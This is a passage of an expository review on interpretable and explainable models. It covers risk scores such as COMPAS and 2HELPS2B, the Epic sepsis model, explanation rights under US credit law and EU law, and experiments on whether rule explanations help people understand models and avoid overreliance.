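Rudin presents the case as an example of how a typographical error can keep someone in prison for years longer. In Wexler's account, the error was an evaluator's answer to a question of opinion, which a check for typing mistakes would not have caught. The case shows that a wrong input can go uncorrected and that secrecy makes its effect hard to prove. We can't conclude that the score caused the refusal, because the board weighed other factors and later released Rodríguez despite the score. With a published points table, he could have quickly worked out the effect of question 19, but he would still have needed the prison to correct the form.

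Transparent scores can also go wrong because of incorrect data. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) mentions a transparent score that, because of such an error, contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

COMPAS may also be simpler than its critics suggest. Its questionnaire yields 137 items, but equivant, the company that sells it, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 items. If each has an independent 1% chance of error, about 23% of people will have at least one wrong item, compared with about 73% for 130 inputs.

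Secrecy causes trouble even if the formula is simple. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls by the same amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this on people in Florida with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation were right, those lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the line bent at about 33 and again at 50, and the score fell more slowly at older ages.

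The bend matters because the news organisation ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship between age and COMPAS score when it concluded that being black raised a person's score. After subtracting their estimate of the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues found no clear sign that the score depended on race. But their estimate depends on assumptions that only the company can check. The company replied that its guide was an informal description, and that the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its logic.

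The people it scores do not have that access. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing if the report warned them that the company does not disclose the weights. Rudin and colleagues point out that a judge who does not know how much a criminal record contributed to the score cannot sensibly adjust the score for something new, such as a drug treatment programme. New York's parole board was still using COMPAS in 2023, when the law professor Martha Rayner criticised its secrecy in a newspaper article described by Fordham Law (2023).

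People can know what goes into their score and still have no way to improve it. Louisiana now uses a risk score called TIGER to decide who can seek early release. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the score relies on facts prisoners cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Very ill patients can have seizures with no outward signs, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals must choose whom to monitor and for how long. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) used RiskSLIM to produce a points table for seizure risk from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals.

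The score, called 2HELPS2B, has six items. A patient gets two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity on the EEG and one point for each of four other EEG patterns. An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one, adds another point.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, then tested it on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centres:

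| Score | Predicted risk of seizure | Patients with seizures, original data | Patients with seizures, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% or more | 84% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804 on the new data and 0.819 on the original data. The average calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit that the researchers had set for clinical use. The score slightly underestimated the risk for new patients with one or more points. One likely reason is that seizures affected 22% of the new patients, compared with about 13% of the original ones.

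The researchers also calculated the score from only the first hour of EEG, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure. About 3% of those who scored zero had a seizure within 72 hours. The researchers recommend stopping monitoring after one hour for these patients, and continuing for at least 12 hours for a score of one and 24 hours for higher scores. A doctor can see the risk behind the recommendation and monitor for longer if 3% seems too high.

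Rudin, who helped to develop 2HELPS2B, says it is as accurate as black-box models. The 2017 paper does not show this, because it compared the score only with other logistic regressions. One of them, with 21 inputs and unrounded weights, had an AUC of 0.837, which is 0.018 higher than that of 2HELPS2B. Doctors lose a little accuracy by using a score they can add up at the bedside. The difference is about as large as the average gap that Selbæk and Hammer found between black boxes and additive models.

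The validation shows that the predicted risks remain accurate in other hospitals. It used past records, so it could not show whether patients do better when doctors use the score. Rudin reports that at two hospitals monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% and 2.8 times as many patients received monitoring. These are a developer's figures from a presentation, and they do not measure how many seizures doctors missed or whether fewer patients suffered brain damage. The score also depends on experts to recognise the five EEG patterns.

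### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, also supplied them with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could use the model without knowing its full formula. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

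This is a strong argument for independent testing but a weaker one for interpretable models. The first version of the sepsis model was a logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because its formula was secret, as with COMPAS. Publishing the formula would not have raised the model's AUC, but hospitals might have noticed a flaw sooner, because one input was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis, in which case the warning comes too late to be useful. The leaked inputs in the heart attack survey caused the same kind of problem.

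In 2022, Epic revised the model, making it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Michigan researchers published another test in 2024, using data from before the revision. The old model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when it could use information from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test when they suspect infection. These results are weak evidence of how well the new version works. A hospital that trains the model on its own patients also needs to test it there, since a good result elsewhere may not apply.

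### A black box that reduced deaths

A randomised trial in Taiwan, published in 2024, tested a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. When the risk was high, the system sent doctors a warning. Among the 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The result was only just statistically significant, and the true relative reduction in the death rate could plausibly be from 1% to 30%.

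The doctors could not follow the network's calculation, but they could examine the patient. Patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care if their doctors got the warnings, and the benefit was mainly in this high-risk group. This is better evidence for a hospital choosing between systems than validation on past records, because it shows what happened to patients when doctors used the model.

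The trial did not include a readable model, so it cannot show that the black box was necessary. Rudin's claim about simple models does not cover raw signals such as an ECG. But the result contradicts the broader view that doctors need to understand a model before it can help their patients.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Courts and hospitals can often use a model without explaining it to the person concerned, but American lenders have had to give reasons since long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, and the regulation's official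 commentary suggests giving no more than four. The lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is simple for a scoring system but harder for a rule list, even though the list is just as readable. The applicant whom the FICO list rated a bad risk failed one rule because of the number of accounts and the other because of the risk estimate. Either could be the principal reason, and the lender might have to report both.

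A lender may use a black-box model and find the reasons for its decisions with a post-hoc method. But the reasons must be the real ones, so an explanation that names the wrong factor breaks the rule even if it sounds plausible. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty. It added that lenders using post-hoc methods must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau can easily reverse such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on guidance, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

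### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit as too weak.

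The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

A lender can follow that suggestion without an interpretable model by entering a lower balance into a black box and checking whether the decision changes. The result is exact for that one change because it comes from the black box itself, not an approximation. But the lender still chooses which changes to report, whereas a rule list shows the applicant all of them. An analyst can read an additive model with 23 curves, but the lender would still have to condense it into a short explanation for the applicant.

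The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Rodríguez had no such procedure. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but the court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

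Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a person makes the decision using the system's output. The decision must significantly affect them, and the system must belong to one of the Act's high-risk categories, which include most credit scoring of individuals. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The article does not require an interpretable model. A bank could use a post-hoc explanation to identify an applicant's high debts, then explain that the score led an officer to reject the application and that the debts were the main reason.

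Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The delay would cover the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems but not the part that contains Article 86, so people could have a right to explanations about a category of systems whose definition does not yet apply. Someone refused a loan in late 2026 would first have to work out whether they could use Article 86 yet, while the data protection ruling already applies.

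## Experiments on how well people understand rules and transparent models

Researchers can ask people whether they understand a model, but a more objective test, called forward simulation, is to show them a new case and ask what the model will predict. Rong, Leemann and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and report that explanations made people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on objectively measured understanding.

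### Rule sets and rule lists

In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared an unordered set of 12 rules with an ordered list of 11. Both models predicted which of six diseases a patient had. Two different algorithms had learned them from the records of about 150,000 patients. Forty-seven students on a data-mining course at Stanford University each saw one of the models and answered 12 questions about it.

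Ten questions were true or false, such as whether smoking and a respiratory illness are enough to be sure that a patient has lung cancer. For the other two, the student had to describe in words all the patients for whom the model predicts a particular disease.

| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
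| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

Students who read the list often forgot to exclude the patients covered by earlier rules. Correct descriptions of the list had to mention these exclusions, so they were about four times as long.

These questions are more like an auditor's than a loan officer's, because a loan officer only has to find the rule for one applicant. Unlike lists, rule sets can apply several rules to the same person. In the set the students saw, an average pair of rules overlapped on about 9% of patients. If two overlapping rules predict different diseases, the reader needs to know how the model chooses between them.

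Finding the prediction is also easier than finding the shortest correct reason for it. *No silver bullet* proposes that people should be able to work out by hand a set of facts that guarantees an interpretable model's prediction, with no unnecessary facts included. In CART's five-leaf tree for the ten borrowers, borrower 1 reaches "default" by having no new account and a missed payment. But the tree predicts default for everyone who missed a payment, so the missed payment alone guarantees the prediction.

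According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), a path through a tree can include any number of irrelevant facts. For rule lists, finding a minimal reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every list. An officer using the three-line FICO list can work out by hand that the applicant's balance did not matter. With 20 lines, the officer could still find the prediction but might give the applicant reasons that had no effect.

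### What makes rules slow to read

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied rule sets to find out which kinds of complexity matter most. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. One version of the rules recommended food and the other recommended medicine.

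Narayanan and colleagues asked participants whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. Lage and colleagues also asked participants to work out a recommendation themselves, and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. Both teams recruited people online and kept only those who passed practice questions, which left 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second, so the general public might find the rules harder than these participants did.

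The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer, first in the food version and then in the medicine version:

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of defining them separately | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
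| One more repetition of the alien's facts in the rules | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

A new concept is a combination of facts that the rules use as a unit. For example, one rule set defined "windy" as an alien coughing or checking the news. New concepts slowed people most, and both teams were surprised that people answered faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time instead of naming it. Nobody in the experiments already knew the aliens' terms. If a bank's rules defined "thin file" as few accounts and no old loans, loan officers who already use that term might not need to look it up.

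The effects on accuracy were less consistent. In Narayanan and colleagues' medicine version, longer rule sets led to more errors and additional concepts led to fewer. They suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully. Their accuracy figures are almost certainly direct changes in the share of correct answers, which would mean that accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower with ten lines than with two. They describe the figures as logistic regression weights, but the drop would then be only one or two points, which would not have been statistically significant with 73 people answering 12 questions each.

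Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, but people made the most errors on one type of question, which asked whether changing a fact would change the answer. Their results in the experiments on length imply that someone who worked out 90% of recommendations correctly would get only 62% to 69% of these questions right, while guessing would get 50%. A refused applicant who asks a loan officer what would have changed the decision is asking this kind of question.

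In early trials, both teams also found that rules seemed easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs, but neither team compared the two formats in its main experiments. The finding is relevant to language models because they often give their reasons in prose.

*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) questions the assumption that simpler rule models are more interpretable, focusing on how plausible people find them. People might think a rule with three conditions is better supported than a rule with one, even if the longer rule is no more accurate.

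People can also understand several formats equally well and still disagree about which to use. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four versions of models for loans and online fraud: a mathematical formula, two forms based on points, and a rule showing the direction of each input's effect. With every version, people correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of cases, though the question may have been too easy to reveal differences. Finance and risk staff preferred the directional rule in 57% of assessments and points in 29%, while AI researchers preferred points in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Developers who choose the format they like best may therefore end up with one that suits their users less well.

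### Pricing apartments with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or just the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw how much each input added to or subtracted from the price, and others saw only the prediction.

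The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so any differences in people's behaviour on the others came from how the model was presented. In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

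People who could see how the two-input model worked were the best at guessing its predictions. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see how the eight-input model worked were the worst, behind even those who couldn't see how their model worked. Showing a model's calculation may therefore help people follow it only if the calculation is short.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it exactly. People with the transparent two-input model did not follow its predictions any more closely than people with the eight-input black box. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

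The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so it had no selling price. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which was much too high. People who could see the model's workings lowered the price less than people who could not, and they also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

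The later experiments tested possible reasons for this:

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correction of the large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse with a transparent model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse with a transparent model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Worse with a transparent model |
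| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

### Information overload and a possible remedy

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why transparency made people worse at correcting mistakes. One is information overload, where the numbers on the screen distract people from the strange combination of rooms. The other is anchoring, or staying too close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people with the transparent two-input model could accurately guess the excessive price it would predict, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. In the third, people saw their own earlier estimate instead.

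The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but people with a transparent model still corrected its mistakes less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. The message led people to correct the model's predictions more, and the difference between the transparent model and the black box was no longer significant.

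These results are consistent with information overload but do not prove it. The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, which gave people very few extra numbers to read. It is also possible that seeing the model's workings made its predictions seem well founded, and that the warning gave people a reason to doubt them.

A bank could apply the remedy by warning officers about unusual applications, but it would need a way to identify them. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. The third experiment gives some support to asking for an estimate first, but none of the experiments tested hiding the workings until someone asked.

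The researchers had read the model, seen that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this weakness. The pneumonia researchers also found the asthma pattern by reading a model. A bank may therefore benefit from having analysts examine a readable model in advance, even if showing its workings to loan officers does not improve their decisions.

The participants were members of the public who received a fixed payment regardless of their accuracy, and the model was a linear formula. Loan officers with a rule list might behave differently. A rule can at least draw attention to the few facts that decided a case, whereas the apartment model showed the same numbers every time.

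### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Predicting a model's output and describing its rule are slightly different abilities. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested both with an AI that classified graphs by their peaks or troughs, and varied how correct the AI's explanations were. With fully correct explanations, 14 people described the rule correctly, and 12 of them also predicted at least 80% of the AI's outputs. The two measures did not match perfectly, perhaps because a rule can be hard to put into words. A brief mention of "peaks" could also count as a correct description.

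Seventeen people described the rule correctly when the explanations were 85% correct, but only four did at 70% and two at 55%. People can therefore still learn something from explanations that are sometimes wrong, which is the flaw Rudin objects to. However, a person who has learned the AI's rule still does not know whether the rule is right.

A person needs only the inputs and the model to predict an output, but also needs some independent evidence about the case to recognise that the output is wrong. Officer A might have been able to predict all 100 of the model's answers and would still have accepted the 30 wrong ones. Lage and colleagues' participants could check whether a medicine was consistent with the rules, but not whether it would cure the alien.

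Relevant evidence may be something the model does not use. In the 2021 version of the apartment paper, the researchers mention what psychologists call the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. The two-input apartment model also did not use the number of bedrooms, even though it was shown on the screen.

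People can also recognise an implausible price without understanding a model. On the real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made smaller errors than people with one, whether or not they could see how it worked.

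## Experiments on whether rule explanations improve decisions

To measure how rules affect decisions, researchers show one group a model's predictions and another group the same predictions with rules beside them. The effect of the rules is the difference between these two groups, since both may do better than people working alone just because the model is good.

### Anchors

Some of these experiments use anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is an if-then rule. When its conditions are met, the black box almost always gives the same prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

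Suppose a black box *f* makes a prediction *f*(*x*) about an applicant *x*, who meets all the conditions of a rule *A*. Let *z* be a random variant of that applicant, with some entries replaced by values from other people's records. The rule's precision is

precision(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* meets *A* ).

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Its coverage is the chance that a random case meets the rule's conditions. A program cannot test every variant, so it estimates precision from a sample.

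The random forest from the loan example predicts "bad" for an applicant with 18 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 74 and a balance at 40% of the credit limit. With invented figures, the search for an anchor might look like this:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 23 accounts | 71% | 44% |
| Risk estimate below 76 | 83% | 52% |
| Both of these | 96% | 27% |
| Both, and a balance above 30% of the limit | 99% | 15% |

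The program starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It ends with a rule that the officer reads as "With fewer than 23 accounts and a risk estimate below 76, the forest predicts bad." Neither condition is enough alone, since the forest changes its prediction for many variants that meet it, but together they pass the precision threshold. The program stops at two conditions because adding the balance would make the rule apply to far fewer people, even though it would raise the precision further.

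### Predicting income and reoffending

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested anchors on 300 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Half read American census records and predicted whether each person had a high income. The other half read COMPAS records and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

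For each task, 50 people saw only the records, 50 also saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor. Everyone made 10 practice decisions and 50 real ones, and learned after each decision whether it was right. Guessing would have been right half the time. The black-box models were right on about 84% of the income cases that participants saw and about 69% of the reoffending cases.

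On the income task, people who saw predictions did better than people who saw none (p < 0.01), and so did people who saw both predictions and anchors (p < 0.001). These two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). Without the predictions-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the anchors with an improvement that came from the predictions.

On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. People working alone were right 63.7% of the time, so following every prediction would have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

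People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could detect some of the models' errors. Anchors did not significantly improve this ability. The explanations also had no significant effect on people's confidence or on how long they took to decide, so participants probably did not spend much time studying them.

Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were right more often than the model on the same cases. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Of the 14, ten saw reoffending predictions without anchors, three saw them with anchors, and one saw income predictions with anchors.

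The experiment could have missed a small benefit. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With two groups of 50, anchors would have had to raise accuracy by about six points, a little over half a standard deviation, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Insulin advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, separated understanding a system from making good decisions with it. They ran two experiments, each with 45 people who did not have diabetes. Participants imagined that they did, and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual with the help of an invented advice system. One group saw rules, one saw examples of similar past situations, and one saw no explanations.

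The rules were contrastive, meaning they gave both the condition behind the advice and the condition that would have changed it. For instance, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and add that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the explanations described the system accurately.

In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then predicted the system's advice for 30 new situations and picked the factor that would decide it. The second experiment measured how often people followed the advice and how often they chose the right dose. The system was right in only two thirds of cases, which participants could learn during practice, when they found out whether each of their decisions was right.

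The table gives the effect sizes as partial eta squared, which in these comparisons is the share of the variation between people that their group accounts for:

| Measure | Effect size | p | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the deciding factor | 0.41 | < 0.001 | Rules better than examples or nothing |
| Predicting the advice | not given here | 0.264 | None significant |
| Feeling of understanding | 0.26 | 0.002 | Rules higher than nothing |
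| Following the advice | 0.36 | < 0.001 | Rules and examples higher than nothing |
| Choosing the right dose | 0.08 | 0.192 | None significant |

van der Waa and colleagues call the improvement in understanding small. The effect on picking the deciding factor was actually large, but people did not become significantly better at predicting the advice. Their feeling of understanding was also a poor guide, because it had almost no correlation with how well they predicted.

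If people follow more of a system's advice without making more right decisions, some of the extra advice they follow must be wrong. Suppose a system is right two thirds of the time, and people go from following 70% of its advice to following 80%, with no change in their accuracy. The share of right advice they follow must have risen by 7.5 percentage points, and the share of wrong advice they follow by 15 points.

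The evidence is weaker for rules than for examples. The difference between rules and no explanation only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers had excluded one person in the rule group who followed just a third of the advice. With about 15 people in each group, one person can change the result. The study could also have missed a modest improvement in dosing decisions because the groups were so small.

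### Anchors compared with other explanations

Researchers have also compared rules with other ways of justifying a prediction. Deductive explanations apply a general rule to the case, inductive ones generalise from similar cases, and abductive ones give the most likely reason for what is observed. In 2023, Federico Cau, Lucio Davide Spano and two colleagues tested these three logic-style explanations on non-experts making stock-trading decisions. People decided better with deductive or abductive explanations than with inductive ones when the AI reported high confidence, so the results favour rules over examples only when the AI's confidence was high.

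A later analysis gives anchors less support. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from two online experiments. In one, 146 people decided on loan applications with the help of a random forest. Some saw an anchor, and others saw how much each entry, such as income or credit history, had contributed to the prediction. In the other, 96 people screened job candidates and saw either contributions of this kind or a general summary of how the model worked. Everyone also saw the model's confidence.

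When the model was right, its confidence affected people's decisions more than the type of explanation did. According to the coefficients in the analysis, when confidence was low, people made the right decision about 59% of the time with contributions and 49% with anchors or summaries. When confidence was high, they did so about 81% and 73% of the time.

These figures do not show that contributions led to better judgment, because when a model is right, anything that persuades people to follow it makes them more accurate. The analysis of wrong predictions covers only 133 decisions, all with low confidence. It suggests that contributions reduced overreliance among people who say they dislike effortful thinking and increased it among people who enjoy it. The percentages in the paper's text put overreliance at 11% to 28%, but the printed coefficients imply more than 60% for job screening, so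 it is also unclear how common overreliance was.

For loans, the comparison is between a rule and a list of contributions. Cau and Spano describe the difference as one between explaining a single case and explaining the whole model, but an anchor also explains a single case. The comparison leaves out people who saw predictions without an explanation, so it cannot show whether anchors were better than no explanation.

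### Pooled results

Most of these experiments are too small to detect a modest benefit, but a meta-analysis can combine many of them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer et al., 2022), an early example, covered only nine articles. It found a small but statistically insignificant benefit from adding explanations to predictions.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 27 articles on classification tasks. The effects below are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores:

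| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations, against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same comparison, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same comparison, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same comparison, contributions of inputs | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
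| Same comparison, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same comparison, counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Given the spread of scores in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by about one percentage point. They would have needed about 1,900 people in each group, instead of 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The true gain may be even smaller, since the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant when studies at high risk of bias are excluded.

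The last row is the closest to a pooled result for rules, but Haag groups counterfactuals, which describe a change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction, with anchors, which describe what has to stay the same to preserve it. The result could therefore hide a benefit from one and harm from the other. The interval also allows for a gain or loss of two or three percentage points. The differences between types of explanation were not significant, so there is no good evidence that rules are worse than the alternatives.

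A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations, but its results are for a different question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the improvement was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

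That comparison is across experiments that may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and warn that it does not establish a cause. The baseline was people working without AI, so the figure does not measure what explanations add to the same AI's answers. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so the finding is of little use for judging anchors on a loan model.

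In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the
person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In 2024, the same researchers found a gap of 0.23, when most of the systems they studied were not generative. Alufaisan and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale, where 186 of 200 people did no better than the model they were using.

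Explanations may also save time. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found that people given explanations finished sooner, but the explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system and sometimes increased them. For a bank with thousands of routine applications, the time saved could be worthwhile if accuracy did not suffer.

Averages can also hide large effects in particular settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave experts doing a manufacturing task heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. The experts' median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with predictions alone. Any theory of why explanations usually add so little must also account for large gains like this one.

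### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people use an explanation to check an AI's prediction only if the effort seems worthwhile. They can also accept the prediction without checking it or do the task alone. If checking is as hard as doing the task, an explanation gives people no new reason to check.

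A model might answer a question about a long passage and give its reasons in prose. Checking those reasons against the passage can take as long as answering the question from the passage, so many people will just accept the answer.

The reward for a right answer also affects how much effort checking is worth. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and each right answer earns 50 cents. Accepting every answer earns an average of 40 cents per answer. Someone who could catch and correct every error would earn 50 cents, so checking an answer is worth at most 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent.

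To test the account, the researchers asked online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw its route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

Across five experiments with 731 people, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward:

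| What changed | Effect on accepting wrong exits |
|---|---|
| A highlighted route in small or medium mazes | No clear difference from the suggestion alone |
| A highlighted route in large mazes | Fewer accepted |
| Written directions ("left, up, right...") instead of a highlighted route | More accepted |
| A route that turns blue after crossing a wall | None accepted |
| A reward of 50 cents per maze instead of one cent | Fewer accepted |

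The small mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the large ones 50. Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted route, but participants had to trace each step themselves. The directions were no better than the suggestion alone at any maze size. Prose explanations can likewise contain everything a reader needs and still be too tiring to check.

Only 15 people saw the route that turned blue, and the researchers compared them with participants from the earlier experiments. The result shows that overreliance can disappear when an error is obvious, but a bank's software could colour an error blue only if it had already located the error.

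The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the AI's help by letting them solve mazes alone for a set payment or accept less money for its suggestion. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that people valued the help more in harder mazes, and valued a highlighted route more than written directions. This supports the idea that they weighed effort against reward.

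Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes as well, but it did not. They suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough. That is possible, but their account would be easier to test if they specified in advance how much effort an explanation has to save to reduce overreliance.

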